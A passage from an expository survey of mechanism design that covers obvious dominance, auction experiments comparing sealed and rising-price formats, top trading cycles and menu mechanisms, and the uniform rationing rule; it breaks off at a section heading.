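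Suppose a seller with cost 0 asks bidder 1 first and receives a bid of 5/3. She can now pretend to bidder 2 that her cost is 0.7 and that she accepts only 2, and neither bidder can detect this. Half the time bidder 2 pays 2, and otherwise she still has the 5/3, so she expects about 1.83 instead of 1.67.

If the seller must publicly announce her minimum price before anyone bids, she cannot tell the two bidders different things. The announcement reveals nothing about the bids, so in a second-price auction it would not give either bidder a new way to react to the other. Banchio and colleagues find that a rising-price auction held through private conversations is still credible when public announcements are impractical. Once the seller finds one bidder willing to pay a high price, she does best to ask the other whether he will beat it and then return to the first, as the rules require.

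## Auction experiments on finding the dominant strategy

Honest bidding is weakly dominant in both a sealed second-price auction and a rising-price auction, and if everyone bids honestly, the two produce the same winner and price. Sales at auction houses don't reveal whether people do bid honestly, because only the bidders know what an object is worth to them. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set these values by telling each subject how many dollars a virtual prize is worth to them and paying the winner that value minus the price.

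Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, compared rising-price and sealed auctions. Each subject knew her own value exactly, and a high value for one subject made high values for the others more likely. Subjects played 30 consecutive auctions in the same format. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, reports that the price equalled the second-highest value, as it should under honest bidding, in 76% of the rising-price auctions but in at most 20% of the sealed ones. Prices in the sealed auctions were persistently above the second-highest value.

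Levin and colleagues attribute the difference to what bidders learn in each format, which helps them eliminate errors. In a sealed auction, bidding a little above one's value raises the chance of winning only when the bidder would not want to win, which the researchers call "far from obvious". However, only two groups played each format, and each group counts as a single observation because its members influence one another. The price in each auction also depends on one bidder's decision, so 76% is not the share of people who bid honestly.

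In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) repeated the comparison with 144 students in 36 groups of four, with half the groups in each format. Each subject's value was the sum of an amount between $10 and $110 that was common to the group and a private amount between $0 and $20. Subjects saw only the sum. Each group played ten auctions, then ten of an unfamiliar variant, which Li added because subjects might already know rising-price auctions. In the variant, the price included a random surcharge between $0 and $3, and the highest bidder won only if her bid exceeded the second-highest bid plus the surcharge. The table gives the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid honestly.

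| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With surcharge | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

If everyone bid honestly, the winner of a standard auction would gain about $4 on average, less than the average error in the sealed format. The rising-price format was also more likely than the sealed format to end within $2 of the predicted price, by 31 percentage points in the standard auction and 28 in the variant.

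In a third comparison, four players divided four cash prizes in an order set by random priority numbers. In one format, everyone submitted a ranked list, and each player in turn received the highest prize left on her list. In the other, the players took turns picking a prize. To rank honestly, players only had to list larger amounts first, but 29% of the lists contained an error, most often a swap of the top two prizes. The result differed from what honest play would have produced in 36% of the games with lists, compared with 7% of the games where players picked in turn.

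After each auction, the subjects saw all the bids and then played again with the same people. The ten rounds therefore form a longer game in which people can react to earlier bids and truthful bidding is not dominant. Li acknowledges this and assumes that subjects treated each round separately. In an additional experiment, 404 subjects divided prizes of up to $15 only once, which avoids the problem. The outcome differed from the truthful one in 40% of games where subjects submitted lists and 8% of games where they picked prizes. Li did not run a one-time version of the auctions.

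### Obvious dominance

Li's explanation for these differences is obvious dominance, which came up earlier with open votes. An *earliest point of departure* between two strategies of one person is an information set that she can reach with either strategy and at which they choose different actions for the first time. Let u be her utility, and let g(h, sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) be the outcome if play continues from history h with these strategies. A strategy Sᵢ is *obviously dominant* for her if, for every other strategy Tᵢ and every earliest point of departure I between them,

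max u(g(h, Tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)) ≤ min u(g(h, Sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)),

where the maximum and the minimum each range over all histories h in I and all strategies s₋ᵢ of the others. Weak dominance compares Sᵢ and Tᵢ against the same behaviour by the others. Here the others may behave as badly as possible for her after Sᵢ and as well as possible after Tᵢ.

Suppose a bidder values a painting at 10, and nobody wins if the last bidders tie.

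| Decision | Worst gain if honest | Best gain if not |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed auction: bid 10 or 11 | 0, if someone bids more | 10, if she wins at price 0 |
| Rising price at 6: stay or leave | 0, if she leaves later | 0 |
| Rising price at 10: leave or stay | 0 | 0, if she wins at 10 |

Honesty is obviously dominant in the rising-price auction but not in the sealed auction. The rising-price result depends on the rule for ties. If a lottery picks a winner among bidders who leave together, leaving at 6 could give a bidder who values the item at 10 an even chance of gaining 4. Her average gain of 2 is better than her worst gain from honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant in this version. It remains weakly dominant if she and her rivals learn only about decisions at earlier prices.

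Li interprets an obviously dominant strategy as one that a person can recognise without reasoning case by case. A bidder who cannot reason this way knows what might happen after each of her actions but not how it depends on the other bids. She knows that in a sealed second-price auction she will either win at a price no higher than her bid or lose and pay nothing. The same is true of a *third-price auction*, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid, but truthful bidding is not dominant there. If she values the item at 10 and her rivals bid 12 and 3, she gains 7 by bidding 13 and nothing by bidding 10. Because she cannot tell the two auctions apart, she cannot be sure that truthful bidding is safe in either. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is weakly dominant in every game that looks the same to such a person.

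Bidders can recognize a dominant strategy even when an auction's rules are too complicated for them to check. Li describes an auction in which the US Federal Communications Commission bought back broadcasting rights from television stations. The commission made each station an offer. A station that refused kept its rights. If it accepted, the commission either bought the rights at that price or made a lower offer. Complicated algorithms determined the offers, since nearby stations can interfere with one another, and most bidders lacked the computing power to check them. But a station could still see that it should keep accepting until the offer fell below the value of its rights.

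### Announcing everything in turn

Disclosure often destroys weak dominance, but it never destroys obvious dominance. The test for obvious dominance compares every outcome that can follow a person's truthful answer with every outcome that can follow a lie. Telling other participants more does not change these outcomes, and telling the person herself more can only rule some out.

Mackenzie (2018), in *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*, generalises this. If any game implements a social choice function in obviously dominant strategies, so does a *round table mechanism*, in which people take turns making public announcements about their types. For rules that use chance, the organiser makes one random draw at the start to choose a round table mechanism. Mackenzie also shows that a rule without chance can be implemented in obviously dominant strategies exactly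 when truthful reporting is weakly dominant in some round table mechanism that implements it.

A rising-price auction can be written as an extensive game. In the version that Li uses to avoid ties, bidders take turns in a fixed order, and each either raises her bid by a dollar or leaves for good. Everyone hears every decision.

Some strategy-proof rules cannot be implemented in obviously dominant strategies. *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Golowich and Li, 2022) calls a yes-or-no question about an agent's type obvious if every outcome that can follow a true answer is at least as good for that agent as every outcome that can follow a false one. With finitely many types, a rule can be implemented in obviously dominant strategies exactly when such a question exists however the agents' possible types are narrowed down, as long as more than one type profile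 remains.

Majority voting among three people has no obviously dominant version. By Bade and Gonczarowski's result on two-candidate rules, such a version would have to let the first voter elect one of the candidates on her own, which majority rule does not allow. They also show that choosing the median of the voters' favourite positions on a line has no obviously dominant version, although choosing the leftmost or rightmost favourite does.

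The same difficulty arises when a seller auctions two objects. Bade and Gonczarowski consider a rising-price auction for a bottle of wine followed by one for a violin. One person bids in both, and the other violin bidders know nothing about the wine auction. Suppose she values the wine at 4 and the violin at 10, and the price of the wine is 3. She might end up with nothing if she stays, and she might get the violin for free if she leaves. Bidding honestly is safe because her decision about the wine cannot affect the violin auction, but she has to hold the violin auction fixed to see this.

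Arribillaga and colleagues propose obvious strategy-proofness with respect to a partition, which allows for some reasoning of this kind. The partition divides the participants into groups. Each participant holds fixed one possible combination of strategies for the others in her group at a time, and makes the worst-against-best comparison only over the strategies of people outside it. Arribillaga and colleagues suggest that members of a group may have talked beforehand and know what to expect of one another.

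Majority voting passes this weaker test if voters 1 and 2 form a group, vote in secret, and leave any tie to voter 3. Suppose voter 1 prefers A. If voter 2 votes A, an honest vote elects A. If voter 2 votes B, an honest vote leaves the decision to voter 3, while a lie elects B. In both cases, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying.

### A clock that only displays the result

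A rising-price auction differs from a sealed one in several ways besides obvious dominance. Subjects see the price move and answer one small question at a time. In Li's experiment, they also saw how many rivals remained. To separate these features, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's experiment in *Obviousness around the clock* (2021) and added three intermediate formats. In one, subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising clock determine the result. This is the same game as the sealed auction, because nobody can react to the clock. In another, subjects bid on the clock without seeing when rivals left.

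Zhang gives the share of the gap in dishonest bidding between the sealed and the full rising-price auction that each added feature removes.

| Format | Is honesty obviously dominant? | Share of the gap removed by the added feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | no | – |
| Sealed bids, then a clock displays the result | no | about half |
| Bidding on the clock, rivals' exits hidden | yes | 12%, not statistically significant |
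| Bidding on the clock, rivals' exits visible | yes | almost 40% |

Seeing rivals leave helped subjects significantly, but only when they saw it while they were bidding. Obvious dominance alone would predict an improvement only in the third row, and it would not predict this effect, because a bidder with a known value should leave at that value whatever the others do.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that the gap between the two auctions offers "rather limited support" for Li's theory. In a summary of the study, *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, they argue that people do not look for a dominant strategy and have to discover it through feedback. Consistent with this, subjects who only watched the clock lagged about one round behind those who bid on it, since they had not yet seen a clock when they made their first bid.

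The shares come from adding the features in one particular order. Bidding price by price might have had a larger effect if subjects had not already seen the clock. The 12% estimate, though not statistically significant, is also consistent with a modest real effect.

Experiments on assigning objects give obvious dominance more support. Bó and Hakimov (2024), whose results Zhang reports, compared three procedures in which people have an order of priority. Subjects were truthful 72% of the time when they submitted ranked lists and 75% when they picked one object at a time but could lose it and have to pick again, a difference that was not significant. When each pick was final, which makes honesty obviously dominant, the rate rose to 98%. However, people did not receive better objects than with tentative picks, which suggests that many of the errors with tentative picks did not affect the result.

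An obviously dominant strategy can still be hard to carry out. In an experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2026), subjects divided a fixed amount of a good, and each had an ideal share. In one procedure, they chose at each step whether to stop or let their share change by one more unit. Honesty was obviously dominant, and individual choices were consistent with it more often than under sealed reports. But the procedure produced the correct division no more often than sealed reports did, which Brown and colleagues attribute to mistakes that add up over several decisions.

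Showing bidders when rivals drop out can make bidding more honest, even when it means honest bidding is no longer weakly dominant. Kagel and Levin (2009) compared three auctions of several identical units: a sealed auction and two rising-price auctions in which bidders reduce their demands as the price rises. Subjects could see rivals drop out in only one of the rising-price auctions. Bidding was closest to honest in that format, although honesty was only an ex post equilibrium there and was weakly dominant in the other two.

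### Comparing neighbouring bids

Zhang proposes that people can find a dominant strategy by comparing it with similar ones. Suppose a bidder values an object at $3.50 in a sealed second-price auction. Bids must be whole dollars from $0 to $7, and nobody wins if the highest bid is tied. Her dominant bid is $4. To see that $4 is better than $7, she has to consider the three cases where the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, because bidding $7 would then win at a loss. Comparing two neighbouring bids requires considering only one case.

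| Change in her bid | Highest rival bid at which it matters | Effect on her gain |
|---|---|---|
| From $2 to $3 | $2 | +$1.50 |
| From $3 to $4 | $3 | +$0.50 |
| From $4 to $5 | $4 | −$0.50 |
| From $5 to $6 | $5 | −$1.50 |

Whatever bid she starts from, the bidder reaches $4 by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring bid. Zhang calls a mechanism *local improvement solvable* if every such series of improvements ends at a dominant strategy. If all strategies count as neighbours, this only requires a dominant strategy to exist, but with fewer neighbours it is stricter. For example, if someone would earn 1, 0 and 2 from three options in a row and compares only adjacent ones, she can get stuck at the first.

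Bidders facing a rising clock have to make these comparisons. At a price of $3, choosing whether to leave or stay until $4 amounts to choosing between bids of $3 and $4. A clock that only displays the result also draws attention to the comparisons, although truthful bidding is not obviously dominant in that format. Zhang therefore predicts that people will find the dominant strategy more often when a procedure makes the comparisons easy to notice.

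The two accounts disagree about some games, including three that Zhang discusses.

| Game | Is the best strategy obviously dominant? | Do comparisons of neighbours always lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a number | no | yes |
| Chess, if White can force a win | yes | no |
| Sudoku | yes | no |

In a small version of the first game, two players each pick a number from 0 to 3 and receive that number plus ten times the other's. Raising one's number by 1 always earns 1 more, so 3 is dominant. It is not obviously dominant, because picking 3 earns only 3 if the other player picks 0, while picking 0 earns 30 if the other picks 3. In chess, a strategy that forces a win is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win, but this does not help White find it. A Sudoku puzzle has no other players, so the solution is obviously dominant if only a correct grid earns a prize. Someone with two wrong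 cells gains nothing by correcting one, so comparing similar grids does not lead to the solution.

Li had already noted that a multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy. The chess and Sudoku examples show that obvious dominance does not account for the difficulty of searching for a strategy. However, Zhang judges the difficulty of the three games by intuition and reports no experiments on them.

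Zhang's condition alone cannot explain the laboratory gap either, because the sealed second-price auction meets it. The explanation depends on how noticeable the comparisons are, and Zhang does not formally define noticeability. Zhang acknowledges that the clock that only displays the result might work through feedback instead. Zhang also acknowledges that the account does not explain why seeing rivals leave helps, or why people bid too much rather than too little.

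Another experiment fits the account, but only weakly. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) told some bidders in a sealed auction that their rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid only determined whether they bought at that price. This description makes it easier to see why honest bidding is safe, but it did not lead to more of it. Zhang points out that bidders still had to name a single number, and nothing made them compare it with the next number.

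Catonini and Xue (2026) propose *local dominance*, in which a person compares two actions at a single point in a game by supposing that she will continue in the same way after either. In a rising-price auction where people bid in turn, a bidder can compare leaving now with bidding once more and leaving at her next turn. If the price is still below her value, the extra bid either wins the object at a profit or makes no difference to her. According to Zhang, local dominance is the same as obvious dominance when everyone moves once and simultaneously, so the sealed second-price auction fails this test too.

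### When a lie always costs something

Cason and colleagues (2006) found that subjects used their dominant strategies more often in a secure mechanism than in a strategy-proof one that also had bad Nash equilibria. Both mechanisms used sealed reports, so the difference cannot come from subjects seeing others' reports before choosing their own.

The thermostat example suggests a reason. If Ana reports a temperature d degrees away from her ideal, her total of discomfort and payment rises by d²/2 whatever Ben reports, so a report that is 2 degrees off always adds 2. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 10 who bids 13 loses money only if the highest rival bid is 11 or 12, apart from ties, so in most auctions she would see no sign of her mistake. Experiments that Zhang cites also found that changing the payoffs from dishonest bids affects behaviour sharply in sealed auctions but little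 in rising-price ones.

However, the two mechanisms that Cason and colleagues tested also implement different rules. Their comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of format, as Li's does, or separate the effect of the number of equilibria from the effect of how much a player loses by lying.

### Doctors, students and scholarships

People also misreport when the stakes are much higher than in a laboratory. The National Resident Matching Program assigns graduates of American medical schools to their first jobs. Applicants rank the jobs, and the program's algorithm applies to them in that order on each applicant's behalf, while hospitals hold on to the best applicants so far. In simulations, an applicant had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by misreporting, and the program advises people to rank jobs in their true order. But in a survey by Rees-Jones (2018), which Li cites,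 17% of applicants said they had not. In a separate experiment using the same algorithm, with money at stake, 23% of medical students who had recently taken part in the program submitted untruthful lists.

Surveys record what people say they did, and researchers cannot check these reports against their true preferences. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) avoided this problem by studying admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, where applicants could rank the same programme both with and without a scholarship. Some ranked the unfunded option above the funded one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. Researchers later found the same mistake in Hungarian university admissions.

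This method detects a mistake without knowing how an applicant compares different programmes, but it misses every other kind of misreport. It also cannot show why people make the mistake. One applicant may think the order does not matter because she is sure she will not get the scholarship, while another may believe that asking for money lowers her chance of admission. Neither the survey nor the admissions data compare two procedures, so they cannot show whether asking for one choice at a time would have prevented the errors.

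Telling people that honest reporting is safe may not be enough, and they sometimes have good reason to doubt this. Li notes that the resident matching program once claimed its algorithm rewarded honest rankings when it did not. Google made a similar mistake about its early advertising auctions.

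## Assigning objects by turns and by trading cycles

In the experiments on dividing prizes, people made fewer mistakes when they took turns picking than when they submitted ranked lists. Both games implement the same social choice function, *serial dictatorship*, in which people have a fixed order of priority and each gets her favourite among the objects that nobody ahead of her has taken.

Suppose colleagues 1, 2 and 3, with priority in that order, must divide offices a, b and c, one each. Each ranks the offices strictly and cares only about which one she gets. There are 216 preference profiles but only six possible assignments. If colleagues 1 and 2 both rank the offices a-c-b, colleague 1 gets a, colleague 2 gets c and colleague 3 gets b, whatever her own ranking is.

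In the one-shot game, everyone submits a full ranking without seeing the others'. Person 1 gets the office at the top of her list, so she gets her favourite by ranking honestly. Person 2 gets whichever of the remaining two he ranks higher, so he also does best by ranking honestly. Person 3 gets the last office whatever she writes. Truthful reporting is therefore weakly dominant, which means the rule is strategy-proof.

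Person 1 now picks an office in front of the others, and then person 2 picks one of the remaining two. Person 1 has three strategies. Person 2 has three information sets with two offices at each, so he has 2³ = 8 strategies. Person 1 keeps the office she picks under all eight, so picking her favourite is weakly dominant. Person 2 also keeps his pick, so always picking his favourite of the remaining two is weakly dominant for him. Person 3 gets the last office without moving. If person 1 picks a, she reports only that her ranking is a-b-c or a-c-b, and the organiser does not need to know which.

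### Asking person 2 first

Wang and Zheng opened the January 2025 version of their paper with this game and then changed the order of moves. Person 2 first reports his whole ranking. The organiser tells person 1 only whether person 2 ranked a first, and she picks an office. Person 2 then gets whichever remaining office he ranked higher. Person 1 now has two information sets and 3² = 9 plans, such as taking a if person 2 ranked it first and b otherwise.

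| Person 2 reports | Person 1 takes | Person 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| a-b-c | a | b |
| a-c-b | a | c |
| b-a-c | b | a |
| b-c-a | b | c |
| c-a-b | b | c |
| c-b-a | b | c |

If person 2's true ranking is a-b-c, honesty gets him b, but he can get a by reporting b-a-c. Under the same plan, if he likes b best, he can get it only by claiming to like a best. If he likes c best, honesty does not hurt him under this plan, but it does if person 1 plans to take a when person 2 ranks it first and c otherwise. Person 2 then gets c only by reporting a-c-b. Honesty is therefore not weakly dominant for any of his six rankings.

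Person 1 keeps whatever she picks, so each plan gives her, in at least one of the two cases, a worse office than she could have had. Like voter 3 in the roll call, she would follow either plan only out of a grudge or for a bribe. Truthful reporting by everyone is still an ex post equilibrium.

Neither the order of asking nor the information by itself stops truthful reporting from being weakly dominant. The table shows whether truthful reporting is weakly dominant when persons 1 and 2 each report a full ranking.

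| | The second to answer learns nothing | The second learns whether the first ranked a top |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 answers first | yes | yes |
| Person 2 answers first | yes | no |

Person 2 can safely hear about person 1's report because nothing he does can change her office, but telling person 1 about his report is unsafe because her choice determines which offices are left for him.

### Top trading cycles

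Serial dictatorship takes no account of who has which office now. Suppose that person 1 already has a, person 2 has b and person 3 has c, and that they would like to trade. David Gale's *top trading cycles* rule, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974, works in rounds:

1. Everyone points to the owner of her favourite office among those still available, who may be herself.
2. Anyone who is part of a cycle of pointing gets the office she is pointing to and leaves with it.
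3. The others start again with the remaining offices.

Every round has at least one cycle, because following the pointing from person to person must eventually lead back to someone already visited.

| Person | Owns | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b-c-a |
| 2 | b | c-a-b |
| 3 | c | b-a-c |

In the first round, person 1 points to person 2, while persons 2 and 3 point to each other and swap. Person 1 keeps object a, her last choice. If person 3 liked a best instead, person 1 would point to person 2, person 2 to person 3, and person 3 to person 1, and all three would get their favourites.

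Person 1 cannot improve her result by lying. If she points to person 3 instead, persons 2 and 3 still point to each other and swap. In general, suppose person i would leave in round k if she reported honestly. Whatever she reports, everyone who leaves before round k makes the same trades. Those who leave in round 1 point to someone in their own cycle. Those who leave in round 2 get the office they like best among those left after round 1, so until they leave they point to the owners of offices that go in round 1 or to their own trading partners, never to i. The same argument applies to each later round before k. No report can therefore get i an office that goes before round k, and honesty gets her the best of the others. The rule is strategy-proof, that is, truthful reporting is weakly dominant in its one-shot game.

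Nobody ends up with an office she likes less than her own, because she can always point to herself. Economists call this property *individual rationality*. According to a theorem stated in *A characterization of strategy-proof probabilistic assignment rules* (2025), when people may have any strict ranking, top trading cycles is the only rule without chance that has this property, is strategy-proof, and never leaves a way to make someone better off without harming anyone else. An organiser who wants all three properties must therefore use this rule, but can still choose the game that implements it.

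Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, show that top trading cycles is also the only strategy-proof rule that meets weaker conditions, which concern only individuals and pairs of people. So no strategy-proof rule meets these conditions if the organiser has to limit the length of cycles, for example by allowing only swaps between two people.

### Pointing aloud

Suppose the three people now point aloud in the order 1, 2, 3. Person 1 has the ranking b-c-a, and person 2 points to c whatever he hears. Person 3 plans to point to b if person 1 does, and to a if person 1 points to c.

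| Person 1 points to | Person 3 points to | Who trades | Person 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | b | 2 and 3 | a |
| c | a | 1 and 3 | c |

Person 1 prefers c to a, so she does better by lying. Truthful reporting is therefore not weakly dominant. In both rows, person 3 gets the office she points to, so she again has no selfish reason to treat the two cases differently.

One remedy is to ask people in private. Mackenzie and Zhou (2022), in *Menu mechanisms*, study procedures in which people pick from menus of things they might end up with. For top trading cycles, the organiser privately asks each person to pick an office from those still available, and asks her again only if someone else leaves with the office she picked. She can tell from the menu which offices have gone, but not who has picked which.

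This may still reveal too much if the organiser chooses the wrong order. Suppose she begins with person 1 and then always goes to the owner of the office just picked. Person 2 plans to keep b. Person 3 plans to pick a if all three offices are on her menu, and to keep c if b is already taken.

| Person 1 picks first | What happens next | Person 3's menu | Person 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | person 2 keeps b, and person 1 picks c | a, c | a |
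| c | person 3 answers immediately | a, b, c | c |

Although nobody has seen anybody else's pick, person 3 can react to person 1's pick, and person 1 again does better by lying. Mackenzie and Zhou avoid this by always asking the lowest-numbered person who has an answer to give. Person 2 then answers before person 3 regardless of what person 1 picks, so person 3 sees the menu {a, c} in both cases.

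A menu mechanism is reaction-proof if, whenever one person can distinguish two ways another may have behaved, the other person's object is already certain in at least one of the two cases. This condition is stricter than the one Wang and Zheng later called by the same name, and closer to their strong reaction-proofness. Top trading cycles with private menus and a fixed order is reaction-proof in this stricter sense, because a person can change someone else's menu only by leaving with an object.

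### Everywhere dominance

A weakly dominant strategy may prescribe bad moves after a player has mistakenly departed from it. Mackenzie and Zhou therefore define *everywhere dominance*. A strategy is everywhere dominant if, at every point where the player moves, continuing with it is at least as good for her as any alternative, no matter what she and the others have done so far or what the others will do.

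Suppose person 1, who ranks the offices b-c-a, picks c by accident, and person 3 then decides to keep c. The organiser asks person 1 to pick again, from a and b. In a gradual mechanism, she would have no honest answer left, but here she can pick b, her favourite remaining office, and doing so is still best for her.

Mackenzie and Zhou prove that always picking one's favourite from the menu is everywhere dominant under the following conditions:

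- The rule is strategy-proof, and it selects the outcome that results when everyone picks this way.
- Each person may have any strict ranking of the things she could get.
- The mechanism is reaction-proof.
- Nobody can pick the same thing twice. Alternatively, what a person has passed over never appears on her menu again.

They also find conditions under which every everywhere dominant equilibrium leads to the outcome the rule prescribes. The conditions are that nobody is indifferent between different objects and that the rule is *group strategy-proof*, meaning that no group can lie together in a way that benefits one member without harming another. These conditions rule out harmful duplicates like the one that made Ben lose his bench. Top trading cycles is group strategy-proof, as *Local Priority Mechanisms* (2023) notes.

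Everywhere dominance and obvious dominance both imply weak dominance, but hiding other people's choices can only help make honesty everywhere dominant, while revealing them can only help make it obviously dominant. Mackenzie and Zhou give a two-person example in which the organiser's only decision about information is whether the second mover can tell two histories apart. If the second mover can't, honesty is everywhere dominant but not obviously dominant. If the second mover can, honesty is obviously dominant but not everywhere dominant.

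Menus also have a practical drawback, because people often have to wait for one another. Mackenzie and Zhou cite the American job market for clinical psychologists, which had such bottlenecks when employers and applicants conducted it by telephone.

### Renouncing, designating and asserting

With three or more people, generally no game implements top trading cycles and makes honesty obviously dominant. In the example, if person 1 honestly picks b, she may end up with a, but if she picks c, she may get c, which she prefers to a. She can see that honesty is safe only by holding the others' choices fixed.

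Chew and Wang designed a procedure that asks smaller questions and so requires less of this reasoning. Wang and Zheng extended it to a wider class of rules and proved that truth is weakly dominant. It runs in stages, each of which has up to three steps:

1. **Renunciation.** The organiser asks the owners one by one whether their favourite is among their own objects. If someone says yes, she goes straight to the third step alone.
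2. **Designation.** If everyone says no, each owner in turn names the person who owns her favourite. That person is her trading partner until he leaves. This step ends as soon as a cycle forms.
3. **Assertion.** Everyone in the cycle picks one of her partner's objects and leaves with it. Someone who has claimed her own objects picks one of those.

The next stage begins with the remaining people and objects. Only owners without a trading partner have to answer again. With the example rankings, the first stage goes as follows.

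| Step | Person | Options | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renunciation | 1 | a / b or c | b or c |
| | 2 | b / a or c | a or c |
| | 3 | c / a or b | a or b |
| Designation | 1 | b (person 2) / c (person 3) | b |
| | 2 | a (person 1) / c (person 3) | c |
| | 3 | a (person 1) / b (person 2) | b |

Person 3's last answer completes a cycle with person 2. Each has only one office to pick, so they swap, and person 1 keeps a. The result is the same as in the one-shot game, but the organiser asks only six questions with two possible answers each and never learns whether person 1 prefers c to a.

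The assertion step matters when someone owns several objects. Wang and Zheng cover Szilvia Pápai's *hierarchical exchange rules*, under which people may start with any number of objects and those who remain inherit what others leave behind. Suppose person 1 owns a and b, person 2 owns c, and person 3 will inherit whatever person 1 leaves. Person 1 likes c best and person 2 likes b best, so each renounces the offices they own. Each has only one possible partner, so the organiser skips the designation step. Person 2 then chooses between a and b, and doesn't reveal that he prefers b until he leaves with it. Person 3 gets a.

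If person 1 owns all three offices and person 2 inherits the two that remain, nobody can trade, so the organiser skips to the assertion step each time and people pick in turn.

### Why leaving is the only signal

Person 3's harmful plan in the open version was to point to b if person 1 did and to a if person 1 pointed to c. Person 3 cannot follow this plan here, because people observe only their own options. In the designation step, she chooses between a and b whichever partner person 1 has named, so she must give the same answer in both cases.

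Person 1 can change what the others observe in two ways. She can claim office a in the renunciation step, which removes it from their options, or her designation can complete a cycle, which removes the offices in that cycle. In both cases, she leaves with an office that nobody can take from her. If she stays, the next cycle consists of other people. Their choices do not depend on her designation, so the same offices disappear whichever partner she named.

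The others can therefore tell an honest person 1 from a lying one only once she has left in one of the two cases, and by then her office in that case is settled. This makes the mechanism strongly reaction-proof, so honesty stays dominant. Wang and Zheng prove this stage by stage for every hierarchical exchange rule. Their proof is more involved than one for a procedure that follows the top trading cycles algorithm step by step, because people mostly report whose menu contains their favourite, not the favourite itself.

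People can answer the renunciation question without holding the others' choices fixed. If person 1's favourite is a, she gets it by claiming it. If she prefers another object, claiming a gives her a, while renouncing it gives her a or something better, provided she is honest later. Honesty is therefore obviously best at this step. In the designation step, she still has to consider the others' possible answers case by case.

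### Picks that may not last

*Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (Bó and Hakimov, 2020) studies a type of menu mechanism in which each person ends up with the last object she picked. If she cannot keep an object, she picks again from a smaller menu without it. In the example, all three people start by picking from a, b and c. Persons 2 and 3 pick each other's offices and swap. Person 1 picked b, which is now taken, so she picks again from a menu containing only a.

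Some strategy-proof rules do not allow such a procedure. Suppose there are four objects. Person 1 gets her favourite, and person 2 gets whichever he prefers of the two objects that person 1 likes least. After person 1 picks her favourite, the organiser still needs to know her second choice to identify those two. But the organiser can ask for it only by taking the favourite off the menu, and person 1 is supposed to keep her favourite.

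Bó and Hakimov call the condition that excludes such cases *monotonic discoverability*. Whenever the picks so far do not settle the outcome, the organiser must be able to tell from them that some person cannot keep her latest pick, and can then ask her to pick again. For rules that never give people an object they would rather do without, they prove that a pick-an-object mechanism can make honest picking a *perfect ex post equilibrium* if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and meets this condition. In such an equilibrium, picking one's favourite is best at every point, whatever has happened before, provided that the others pick honestly from then on.

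This is weaker than dominance because it assumes that people don't react to what they learn from their menus. Deferred acceptance, the algorithm behind the American resident matching program, shows the difference. Suppose applicants apply to one job at a time. If an applicant's menu omits only the jobs that have already rejected her, she learns nothing new from it. Mackenzie and Zhou show that such a procedure is reaction-proof, so honesty is everywhere dominant. But if the menu also omits other jobs she can no longer get, she learns something about the other applicants. Someone can then plan to apply differently depending on what the others seem to have done, so honest applications may no longer be dominant.

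Bó and Hakimov accept the weaker guarantee because they suspect that the simplicity of picking a favourite from a menu helps people, whether or not honest picking is a dominant strategy. If a rule is non-bossy and some game implements it in obviously dominant strategies, a pick-an-object mechanism can give a stronger guarantee by making honesty weakly dominant.

In one experiment with top trading cycles, more subjects were truthful when they picked objects than when they submitted lists. Some cases also allowed a procedure with an obviously dominant strategy, in which owners say whether one of their own objects is their favourite. Subjects were truthful 93% of the time when honesty meant taking their favourite immediately, but only 56% of the time when it meant passing and waiting for something better. People face the same kind of question in the renunciation step, so they may often claim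 their own object when they should renounce it, even though renouncing is obviously dominant in Li's sense.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) had subjects with single-peaked preferences trade objects arranged along a line. They tested one-shot and gradual versions of top trading cycles and of the Crawler, another strategy-proof rule. Honest play would have led to the same assignment in all four. The gradual version of top trading cycles did no better than the one-shot version. The gradual Crawler, the only one of the four in which honesty is obviously dominant, produced significantly more efficient assignments than the others. Chernulich and colleagues attribute its success to its simple stop-or-continue questions.

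## Rationing a good by roll call

Four colleagues have to cover four hours of overtime at a fixed wage. Each has an ideal number of hours, and the further her hours are from it in either direction, the worse off she is. These preferences have a single peak, like those of voters on a line, but each person cares only about her own share. Unless their ideals add up to four, somebody has to work more or fewer hours than she wants.

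The *uniform rule* gives each person either her ideal or a common share. If the ideals add up to more than four hours, there is a shortage, and she gets whichever is smaller. If they add up to less, there is a surplus, and she gets whichever is larger. Only one division of this kind adds up to four hours.

| Ideal hours of persons 1 to 4 | Total | Common share | Hours they get |
|---|---|---|---|
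| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | not needed | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |

The proportional rule, which scales everyone's ideal up or down by the same factor, is simpler, but *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (2023) shows that people can manipulate it. In the second row, person 2 would get two thirds of his ideal, or 1.33 hours. If he claimed to want 4, the requests would total 8, everyone would get half of what they asked for, and he would get the 2 hours he wants.

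### Why sealed reports are safe

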